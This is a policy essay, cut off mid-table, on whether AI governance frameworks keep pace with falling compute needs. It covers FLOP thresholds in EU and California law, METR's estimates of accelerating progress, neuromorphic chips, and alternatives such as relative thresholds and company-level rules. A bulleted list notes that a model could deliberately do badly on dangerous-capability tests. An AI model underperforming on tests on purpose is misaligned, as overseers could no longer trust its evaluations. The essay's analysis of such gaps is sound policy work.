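Anthropic agrees that the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs is in the wrong place. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, said that this threshold alone could miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors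 because he believes its training is more efficient, but he can't be sure because they keep their figures secret.

### Has progress sped up?

The estimates of three- to ninefold a year come from data that end in 2025 or earlier. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, which suggests that the pace has changed since those data were collected. METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks.

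Most of the evidence METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that uses Ho and colleagues' method. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Different choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to the tests than other developers' models. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

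In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at the public models could reasonably argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. A regulator who relied on public test scores might therefore notice an acceleration months after the company did.

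Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research, though it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Reasoning training is a good rival explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI assistance. Anthropic's models didn't start improving faster until late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a clear acceleration around the arrival of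 reasoning models, mostly in programming and mathematics. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace may have doubled once and could now stay steady, whereas if AI assistance is the main cause, the pace could keep rising as the assistants improve.

The method also gives false alarms. In Ho and colleagues' tests on simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of pace within two or three months, but it also flagged an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the trend was steady. METR had much more evidence than this one index, including about 15 interviews and the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

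OpenAI's figures show a sharper change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. General capability scores didn't speed up nearly as much. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, so the gains from two years of ordinary research arrived at once. That would explain a sudden drop without any help from AI, and would mean the sevenfold rate may not last. The new trend also covers less than a year.

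METR's estimate is about capability, so it can't be converted directly into a gain in algorithmic efficiency. As an illustration, if efficiency also improved twice as fast, the sixfold yearly gain would become 6 × 6 = 36-fold, and the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall tenfold in about eight months rather than 15. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, efficiency would have to improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double.

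### How many models are above the thresholds?

Larger training runs push models over a fixed compute threshold, although better methods let developers stay under it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26, both with 90% confidence. They expected the number of models crossing these thresholds to rise each year. By contrast, they forecast a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date.

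Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Developers would have to add about 21 a year from then until the end of 2028 to reach the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range, and about 79 a year to reach the top. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that dozens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, which is consistent with either rate.

A precise count for December 2026 isn't possible from public data because about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure. Many of those are the newest leading models, according to Our World in Data. The highest estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 94 times the EU's threshold and more than nine times California's. The seven largest models all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google.

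These figures have errors in both directions. Any total from the database is too low because some models are missing from it. But when a developer hasn't published its compute, Epoch AI estimates it, often from the hardware and how long it ran, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of other companies' models, as they did Claude's, some of the models listed above 10^26 used less than that.

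Kumar and Manning's forecast also depends on developers continuing to put much more compute into single training runs. If more developers follow Anthropic and improve their models with smaller runs, fewer models could exceed 10^26 than the forecast predicts, even as the number of highly capable models exceeds 2025 expectations.

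## Do the frameworks assume a stable computing baseline?

If the compute needed for a given capability keeps changing, a framework that assumes it is stable will gradually stop covering the models its writers had in mind. Some critics see this assumption in fixed compute thresholds, some in assessments that treat a system as if it never changed, and some in rules that only make sense for one kind of chip. A framework can deserve one of these criticisms and not the others.

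### Fixed compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that training compute is not a meaningful measure of risk and that a fixed threshold is not a sensible way to use it.

The performance that developers get from a given amount of compute changes every year, as they find better data, better training methods and new model designs. Doctors, by contrast, can use the same birth-weight cutoff for decades because babies' weights hardly change. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, Hooker found that the average score of the best small models (up to 13 billion parameters) doubled from 38.59% to 77.15% over two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

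These comparisons probably exaggerate how much compute the small models saved, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a fifth of what a 180-billion-parameter model needs for 3.5 trillion tokens, although the small model has only 4% of the parameters. A fivefold saving is still enough to move a model across a threshold.

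Hooker also doubts that anyone knows where to put a threshold. To choose the number well, a government would have to predict how much compute a model needs before a dangerous ability appears. Scaling laws predict a model's loss fairly well, but they predict individual abilities much less reliably. Coding skill has risen predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while some other skills have risen erratically. Researchers often fit these curves to fewer than 100 models, and governments need forecasts far beyond the data. No government that had adopted 10^25 or 10^26 had explained why it chose that number.

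The 2023 US executive order, for example, set a lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold but did not appear much more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences to just under half of the training data, even if the model learned just as much biology.

Some of Hooker's objections have weakened since July 2024. No deployed model was then known to exceed 10^26 operations, so Hooker could call that threshold a precaution against future models. Epoch AI's estimates now put several models above it. Hooker also complained that governments hadn't explained how to count FLOP. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines answer many of those questions, including how to treat synthetic data. But the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP still applies to a single model. A company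 could pass each task through three models that each took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and none would cross the threshold even though their training took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) turns Hooker's essay into a short guide for policymakers. It argues that more compute doesn't always make a model more capable, and that a more capable model isn't always riskier. Cohere compares measuring AI risk by compute to measuring electrical risk by wattage, because the same wattage can be safe in a refrigerator and deadly in a loose wire. A language model that searches a historical archive may do little harm, but a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes could leave out an allergy.

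The comparison to electricity is a good argument against using compute as the only measure of risk, but a weaker one against using compute at all, because electrical safety rules treat high-voltage lines differently from household wiring.

Cohere predicts three bad consequences of compute thresholds. Developers may hold compute just below the threshold and improve the model in other ways. Regulators may spend their time on large, harmless models while smaller, more dangerous ones escape attention. Safety teams may have to work on hypothetical dangers instead of reducing bias and false information in models people already use. The third is the least convincing as an objection to EU law, because the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses apply regardless of compute. Cohere acknowledges that the Act takes a system's use into account.

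Cohere develops language models and has mixed interests here. A high compute threshold benefits it because it builds small models, including some of those in Hooker's comparisons. But it also builds multilingual models, which need more compute for each extra language, so a single threshold could burden them more than English-only models.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of this, including that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but misunderstands what compute thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should only pick out models for a closer look, and what a developer must do about a model's risks should depend mostly on tests of the model itself. They think the EU's law and the 2023 US order largely followed this approach.

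Other regulators use simple filters too. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether contamination exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the site in detail. The EU's Digital Services Act requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. That threshold gives the regulator a starting point, although a platform's risk doesn't jump when it reaches that size.

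Compute has practical advantages for this purpose, besides being known early. A cloud company can help verify the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Developers who keep the same methods can't easily reduce compute without making the model worse. Compute also roughly tracks a developer's budget. Heim and Koessler estimate the chip cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, though they call their price per chip-hour optimistic. A university laboratory is therefore unlikely to cross either threshold by accident.

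Their framework also does not tie most AI rules to compute. A small model can violate copyright or leak private data, so copyright and privacy rules should cover all general-purpose models. Rules on hiring or public services should depend on how people use the system.

The obvious alternative is to set legal thresholds directly on capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article from the Institute for Law and AI, lists several difficulties with this:

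- A developer can't test a model reliably until it exists, by which time it has already spent the money.
- A model may score well because the test questions were in its training data.
- Different testers can reach different conclusions, and there is no standard method for deciding between them.
- A developer could deliberately make a model do badly on a test for dangerous abilities.
- A failed attempt to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

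The institute therefore recommends using compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to help decide what happens next. It also recommends that every threshold come with a way to update it, because outdated definitions have made earlier technology rules useless or counterproductive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested, similarly calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as the threshold value.

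To see how well this answers Hooker, suppose developers release 200 general-purpose models in a year, and ten of them have a dangerous ability. A compute threshold requires tests for 40 models, including nine of the ten. The other 31 are tested unnecessarily, which wastes some money but does little harm, and one dangerous model goes untested. The next year, better methods let developers train four of that year's ten dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, so those four go untested. Since nobody has to test models below the threshold, the regulator may not find out that it is missing more dangerous models.

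Heim and Koessler treat compute only as a first filter. That is a good answer for the 31 harmless models it caught, because a first filter is supposed to catch more than it needs to. But it doesn't help with the four dangerous models it missed, which is a much worse error because those models never reach the tests that were supposed to correct the filter's mistakes.

A compute threshold can still cover more models than a regulator can examine. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models exceeding 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If the AI Office had enough staff to examine only 40 models properly, it would need another way to choose which of the 165 to examine.

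Heim and Koessler expected the relation between compute and risk to weaken gradually. They may well be right, but with efficiency gains of perhaps three- to ninefold a year, even gradual change can happen faster than a legislature can respond. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no other structural threat to governing AI through compute gets as much discussion as the weakening of these thresholds. Kaplan's disclosure that some frontier-advancing Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that California's threshold already misses some of the models it was meant to cover. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that extra inference compute widens the gap between the models a threshold covers and those it was meant to cover.

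Some dangerous models would fall below any practical compute threshold. The Institute for Law and AI describes MegaSyn, a drug-design tool. Researchers reversed its goal so that it searched for poisons, and in less than six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidates. Such specialised models can take so little compute to train that a threshold low enough to catch them would also catch a huge number of harmless models.

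Hooker's criticism therefore applies more strongly in California than in the EU. The Commission can designate a capable model below 10^25 FLOP, but California has no similar way to designate one below 10^26 operations.

### Systems that change between reviews

The second complaint is that assessments, documents and audits may all describe a system that no longer exists. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that current frameworks suit "static, centrally trained" networks. An auditor can take a fixed copy of such a network, record its weights and repeat a test on it later. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* makes a similar complaint about assessments done before deployment.

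Suppose the bank needs six weeks to assess its chatbot, and the vendor installs a new model every four weeks. The vendor would then replace each model before the bank finished assessing it. If the vendor updated the model once a year, the assessment would describe the current model for 46 weeks out of 52. A framework built on assessments can therefore cope with change that is slow compared with the time an assessment takes.

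NIST's framework, the OECD principles and ISO/IEC 42001 contain no compute threshold, and the Institute for Law and AI notes that the G7's Hiroshima code doesn't propose one either. Kashif and colleagues' list of rules that rely on FLOP includes the EU's AI Act, the 2023 US order and US export controls, but none of these voluntary documents.

The voluntary frameworks also allow for systems that change, at least in their wording. The OECD's definition of an AI system covers systems that continue to evolve after deployment. NIST asks organisations to track emergent risks, and ISO requires a new risk assessment when a significant change occurs.

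An organisation can follow most of NIST's framework without access to a model's internals, including its weights and training checkpoints (copies saved during training). Kashif and colleagues overstate the need for this access when they argue that two of the framework's functions, Govern and Measure, rely on it. A bank that rents a model from a vendor for its chatbot never sees the weights, but it can still test the chatbot's answers, record the results and monitor complaints. Access to the weights would help an auditor, particularly with failures that tests of the output miss.

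A narrower version of the criticism holds, because none of the three documents specifically requires a new assessment when a system becomes more capable. Suppose the vendor's next model is much better at finding security flaws in software. The bank's chatbot answers questions about fees as well as before, so the bank's error rate doesn't change, but a customer could use the chatbot to look for weaknesses in the bank's app. Under NIST's framework, the bank should watch for new risks, but it would find this one only if somebody thought to test for it. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a new assessment would depend on whether the bank had decided that a new model version counts as a significant change.

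The Institute for Law and AI suggests, more speculatively, that the US Food and Drug Administration could treat a large change in training compute as one sign that a medical device needs another review. If the vendor of the triage tool retrains it with ten times the compute, that is a good reason to review it again. A small change in compute would be much weaker evidence that the tool is safe, because even a short round of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour considerably.

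### Is NIST's framework a living document?

The frameworks also have to change. NIST calls version 1.0 of its framework a living document, but set the deadline for a review with formal input from the AI community at "no later than 2028", about five years after publication. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls 243-fold in five years, or nearly 7,800-fold at a rate of sixfold a year.

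Those figures show how different AI could be by the time of the review. NIST's framework has no compute number to update, but its examples and its list of likely harms could be badly out of date by then, even if advice such as "document the system's limits" was still sound.

NIST has moved faster than its deadline. It added the Generative AI Profile after 18 months and released a draft of version 2.0 in December 2026, after almost four years. However, the White House ordered deletions in 2025, as NIST mentions on its website, which shows that a living document can also change for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities.

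A fixed review date is still useful. The Institute for Law and AI cites a survey in which all the US agencies that responded said periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time. Improvement was more likely when the underlying science or technology was changing, and agencies were more likely to carry out a review when they had a clear interval. But revising too often burdens companies, which build their procedures around the text and have to change them each time. NIST could keep its deadline and add an earlier review whenever tests showed a large jump in what the leading models can do, though version 1.0 doesn't commit it to doing so.

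### Chips that don't work like GPUs

The third complaint is about hardware. Developers train today's leading models on GPUs and similar chips, which perform enormous numbers of multiplications in time with a clock. Neuromorphic chips are modeled partly on the brain. They keep memory and computation close together, and many compute only when a signal called a spike arrives.

For example, a security camera might film an empty corridor at 30 frames a second. A conventional neural network that needs a billion operations per frame performs 30 billion operations every second, whether or not anything moves. An event-driven chip does very little until someone walks past. Its workload depends on what happens in the corridor, so it has no single number of operations per second that a rule could use.

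Some neuromorphic chips also change the strength of their internal connections while they run, so they continue to learn after sale. Kashif and colleagues think such chips undermine three common tools of regulation. A FLOP count may miss capable systems because the chips compute with spikes rather than floating-point operations. An auditor can't inspect a fixed set of weights if the weights keep changing. And a developer can't fully document the training data if the system is still learning from what its sensors pick up.

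The paper's main example is NorthPole, an IBM chip. In a 2024 test, a server with 16 NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion parameters. The paper compares this server with one Nvidia H100 configured for the fastest response.

| | 16 NorthPole cards | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 672 watts | 700 watts |
| Sequences processed at once | 28 | 1 |
| Tokens per second, in total | 28,356 | 406 |
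| Time per token | About 1 millisecond | About 2.5 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second per watt | 42.2 | 0.58 |

By these figures, NorthPole was about 73 times as energy-efficient as the H100 and responded 2.5 times as fast. But the H100 processed one sequence at a time while NorthPole processed 28, and GPUs are much more energy-efficient when they handle many requests together. If the H100 could have processed 28 sequences without slowing down or using more power, it would have produced 11,368 tokens a second, or about 16 per watt, and NorthPole's energy-efficiency advantage would have been about 2.6-fold. A real H100 would slow down somewhat, so a fairer test would probably show an advantage between 2.6-fold and 73-fold.

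NorthPole is also a poor example of a chip that escapes compute thresholds, because the test measured inference and the legal thresholds count training compute. Moving a finished model from a GPU to NorthPole doesn't change how much compute its training took. The weights in the test were also ordinary four-bit integers, which an auditor could copy and inspect.

Kashif and colleagues estimate that NorthPole needed roughly a hundredth as many operations as the H100, but nobody reported a direct count. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the usual arithmetic. A model with 3 billion parameters takes about 6 billion operations to produce a token, and changing the chip shouldn't alter that much if the model does the same calculations. Hooker, who criticises FLOP on many other grounds, considers it an advantage that the count stays the same across different hardware. Energy use varies with hardware,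 so a more efficient chip can use much less electricity for the same number of operations.

The EU's threshold counts floating-point operations, whereas the 2023 US order and California's law also count integer operations. On a literal reading, a model trained mainly with integer arithmetic could fall below the EU's threshold, even if it was trained on an ordinary GPU. Heim and Koessler avoid this problem by counting operations of any kind, but a regulator using their approach would still have to decide how many operations to count for each spike.

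New kinds of chip could also make compute harder for outsiders to estimate, because estimates based on the number of chips depend on each chip's speed. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a forum post, argues that published speeds are becoming harder to compare as chip designs diversify, and that they show only a theoretical maximum. A regulator that knows only how many chips a company bought could therefore badly misjudge the company's training compute. The company could still work out the total from the model's size and training data if the model was conventional.

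### How close are neuromorphic chips to frontier models?

They are still a long way off. A 3-billion-parameter model is one sixty-seventh the size of the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, and Kashif and colleagues describe no frontier model trained on neuromorphic hardware. They also report that Intel's Loihi 2 chip used about 0.0025 millijoules to classify an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. GPUs with similar accuracy used 10 to 30 millijoules, or 4,000 to 12,000 times as much. That is impressive for a battery-powered sensor, but reading a digit is far simpler than what frontier models do.

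Manufacturing is another obstacle. Kashif and colleagues call the supply chain "still juvenile", with small production runs and high engineering costs. Researchers also still struggle to scale the systems and connect them to conventional tools. More efficient training on ordinary GPUs is a much more immediate problem for compute thresholds than neuromorphic chips, which aren't a reason to think today's thresholds are missing frontier models. A sudden breakthrough is still possible, and Hooker notes that new designs have disrupted the relation between compute and performance before.

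The criticism is more serious for small devices that learn while people use them. Suppose a company sells 10,000 wearable heart monitors with identical software. Each one adapts to its owner, so a year later there are 10,000 slightly different systems. One of them may have learned to treat its owner's irregular heartbeat as normal and stopped raising the alarm. Testing the original version or another owner's monitor won't reveal this.

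The manufacturer could run the same set of recorded heartbeats through every monitor each week and switch off learning in any that fail. It would learn more about patients' safety this way than from a list of weights. Kashif and colleagues are right that a single inspection before sale isn't enough for such a device, but that doesn't mean nobody can audit it. These monitors would be far below any compute threshold even if they used ordinary chips, so the rules for medical devices and high-risk uses need to cope with them.

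### Where the criticism applies

The three complaints apply to different documents, and the lack of a compute threshold doesn't mean that a framework responds to capability.

| Document | Fixed compute threshold? | New assessment or duties when capability rises? | Trouble with unusual hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | No | Not specifically | Little |
| OECD principles | No | Not specifically | Little |
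| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | If the organisation considers the change significant | Little |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | No | If the change counts as a substantial modification | Yes, if the system learns while running |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, 10^25 FLOP | Yes, through designation and continuing risk assessment | Yes, because it counts only floating-point operations |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, 10^26 operations | Mainly through the developer's own safety framework | Yes, if the chip computes in spikes |
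| Policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | No | Yes, but the companies interpret the triggers | Little |

AI risk-management frameworks therefore don't generally assume a stable computing baseline. The criticism about fixed compute thresholds applies to a few laws, and more to California's than to the EU's. It doesn't apply to NIST, the OECD or ISO, because they don't use compute to decide which systems need attention. But they also don't specify a level of capability, or an increase in it, at which an organisation must reassess a system or strengthen its safeguards.

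This matters most for a developer that relies on NIST's framework alone. Suppose it tests a model in January, finds that the model can't write working malware, and schedules the next review for the following January. In March, its engineers give the model better tools, and it can now write malware. NIST would want the developer's monitoring to detect this change. But if the monitoring covers only accuracy and customer complaints, the developer could miss it until the next review, ten months later.

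A compute threshold wouldn't necessarily help, since better tools may add almost nothing to training compute. Its advantage is that outsiders can see when it is out of date. Anthropic could argue for lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 because it could compare that number with its own training runs. A critic of NIST's framework has to show that organisations are interpreting its general language badly, which is much harder to do from outside.

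## How could a framework keep pace with compute and capability?

To keep a compute threshold current, a regulator could move it or add other criteria. It could also regulate companies or uses instead of models. Researchers have proposed estimating risk continuously for systems that change after an assessment. Each approach would cover something that present rules miss, and most would work better together.

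### Revising the threshold

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI development, proposes letting regulators revise compute thresholds quickly and use capability tests to set them. A regulator might test models for a dangerous ability, find which model with that ability took the least compute to train, and set the new threshold somewhat below that amount.

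How far the threshold must be set below the compute currently needed for a dangerous ability depends on how often the regulator revises it. Suppose that in January the least compute used to train any model with the ability is 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the regulator sets the threshold at half that. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, developers could train an equally dangerous model below the threshold in less than five months. With yearly revisions, the threshold would miss such models for the rest of the year. To last the whole year, it would have to start at 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed falls only threefold a year, a threshold set at half would last between seven and eight months.

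The European Commission already has the power to make such revisions but hasn't used it, so the method depends on the regulator's willingness to act. A lower threshold also affects more companies. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He said it was about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models and could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. His objection is fair if the rule applies to everyone, but a revenue test like California's would exempt most small companies. A hundredfold difference in compute is also a poor guide to the difference in capability, since some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP.

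Tests can only find dangers that somebody thought to test for. The white paper therefore keeps compute as the trigger and uses tests to adjust it.

### A threshold relative to the largest training run

In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described 10^26 FLOP as above the frontier. Epoch AI's highest estimate for a model is now more than nine times that. A threshold defined relative to the frontier moves with it, so no one has to revise it.

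Kumar and Manning describe one version of a relative threshold in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. At the start of each quarter, the regulator looks up the largest training run so far. For the next three months, the rules apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. By their median forecast, a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover about 44 new models a year in 2027 and 2028. The relative threshold would cover about 15, which is much easier for a regulator to plan for, although the 90% range for any one year is roughly 6 to 35.

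Keeping the count steady has a drawback. In the table below, the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year, and training a model that can help make a biological weapon takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026.

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^28 |
| Relative threshold (one tenth) | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
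| New models covered that year (median forecast) | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Compute needed for the ability, same methods | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Compute needed, methods improving sixfold a year | 2 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| Would the threshold cover a model trained with that much? | Yes | No | No |

By the end of 2027, a developer could release a model with this ability without taking on any special duties, though the model would be just as useful to a terrorist as before. Better methods widen this gap, but it would open even if methods didn't improve.

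Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. Position probably matters a lot for some cyberattacks, because last year's model is less useful to someone who steals it if defenders have already used a better model to find and fix the flaws in their software. A relative threshold is a poor fit for biological weapons because nobody can protect people against a new virus that quickly. A regulator could keep a fixed threshold for biological weapons and a relative one for everything else, but the number of covered models would start growing again.

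One very large training run could also suddenly exempt many models from the rules. If a company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to a tenth of that, 10^27, and a rival's model at 5 × 10^26 would fall below it. The regulator would need reliable compute figures for the largest run, but companies often keep these secret. And the largest model isn't always the most capable. A tenth of Epoch AI's highest estimate is 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so a relative threshold would probably miss many of the Claude models that California's threshold misses.

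### Several criteria at once

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that the number of users, the kinds of input and output a model handles, and the size and quality of its training data could also help define thresholds. The EU's law already lists such criteria, but the Commission has to apply them model by model. A rule with several criteria could apply automatically.

The result depends on how the rule combines its criteria, which here are 10^26 FLOP of training compute, a score of 80% on a test of dangerous abilities, and 10 million users.

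| Model | Compute | Test score | Users | Covered if it meets any one? | Covered if it meets two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with old methods | 3 × 10^26 | 55% | 100,000 | Yes | No |
| Efficient, near the frontier | 6 × 10^25 | 90% | 20 million | Yes | Yes |
| Small but popular | 5 × 10^24 | 50% | 200 million | Yes | No |
| Specialised in biology | 10^23 | 20% | 500 | No | No |

A compute threshold alone would cover only the first model, which may be the least worrying of the four. A rule that covers models meeting any one criterion would add the efficient model and the popular one. Requiring two criteria would cover only the efficient model, which would save the regulator work but leave out a chatbot with 200 million users. Neither rule would cover the biology model, because a general test includes subjects it never learned. Adding a criterion for autonomy, such as how long a model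 can work without supervision, wouldn't cover the biology model either.

The additional criteria also become available later than a compute estimate, since a developer can't count users until after release. For an earlier signal, according to Kaplan, Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they reach a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomes shared measures. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay within a limit on loss and still make its model far more capable in later training.

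Somebody also has to write the capability tests and keep replacing them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size like a thermometer's degrees. A rise from 130 to 140 on an index may be a much bigger improvement than a rise from 140 to 150. This is a serious problem for a rule that requires a new assessment after every ten-point rise, but it matters much less for a rule based on whether a model can do a specific thing, such as break into a particular kind of network.

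Like Ball and Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), I worry more about incentives than units. If finding a dangerous ability brings new legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look for it.

 

A regulator could weaken that incentive by requiring the same tests for every model above a low compute threshold and having outsiders run them.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) offers a way to weigh criteria against each other by converting them into expected harm per year. Suppose criminals attempt 200 attacks a year with a model's help, the help raises their success rate from 2% to 3%, and a successful attack does $50 million of damage:

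additional expected harm = 200 × 0.01 × $50 million = $100 million a year

If the developer sold access only to vetted customers and attempts fell to ten, the figure would be $5 million. The calculation puts ability, number of users and safeguards on one scale. But if the true increase in success is somewhere between 0.1 and 5 percentage points, the first result could be anywhere from $10 million to $500 million. The paper's own inputs for cyberattacks are illustrative estimates, so its method is more useful for comparing release plans than for setting a legal limit.

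### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, would apply the law to large AI developers whatever models they train. Their sample text covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

A covered company might have to report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it trains, stores or uses. It would also report major decisions between the scheduled reports. It wouldn't have to work out whether an update counts as a new model, because no legal duty would depend on the answer.

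Regulating companies based on their research spending would cover an efficient developer that spends enough on research but never trains a model above 10^26 FLOP. It would also cover risks that don't belong to any one model, such as a spy stealing a training method, an employee sabotaging a safety system, or the company running hundreds of small models together as a capable system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American law often regulates as companies because their products change quickly. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time, by contrast, because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory.

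Overseeing a whole company is expensive, but only five to ten American companies are expected to be at the frontier. A developer might try to avoid oversight by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Banking law already deals with this by treating companies under common control as one, and with so few developers, a split would be easy to notice.

Small companies are a harder problem. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, matching that run's capability would cost $2.6 million after three years, even at constant chip prices. If it falls sixfold a year, the cost would be about $320,000. A company with a research budget of $20 million could then build a model that once required a frontier developer, and a $1 billion trigger would not apply to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that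 they "do not have any very good answer" for dangerous systems behind the frontier.

California may soon consider a mixture of the two approaches. SB 27, a bill introduced in December 2026, would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over 12 months and have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*. Because the spending test excludes small companies, the bill can use a lower compute threshold than SB 53 without affecting them. But it has the same gap as any other rule that covers only large companies.

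Applying rules to a whole company also requires information about the whole company, such as how it divides its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers regularly disclose this division and that an independent auditor check the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for improving capabilities, 19% for serving customers and 4% for safeguard classifiers. The disclosures would cover experiments and inference, which a threshold for a single training run leaves out. To slow AI development, the paper also proposes capping the share used for improving capabilities, but the disclosures would be useful without a cap.

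Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish their compute allocation too, along with how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Companies would need common definitions for these measures, or one could count an experiment as safety research while another counted the same experiment as capabilities work.

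### Duties when people use a model

A company-level disclosure can show how much inference a developer runs, but not what a particular customer does with it. Ansari (2026) surveys ways to govern models while people use them in *Beyond Training*, and finds that the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice do not cover inference. That is true of the thresholds, but the EU's separate Code of Practice lets developers use inference compute as a trigger for testing.

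Ansari lists twenty mechanisms for monitoring inference, verifying what happened and enforcing limits. Ansari rates fifteen as deployable now and two as roughly two to three years away. Two more need five to ten years of research, and one is speculative.

| Purpose | Currently deployable | Not yet deployable |
|---|---|---|
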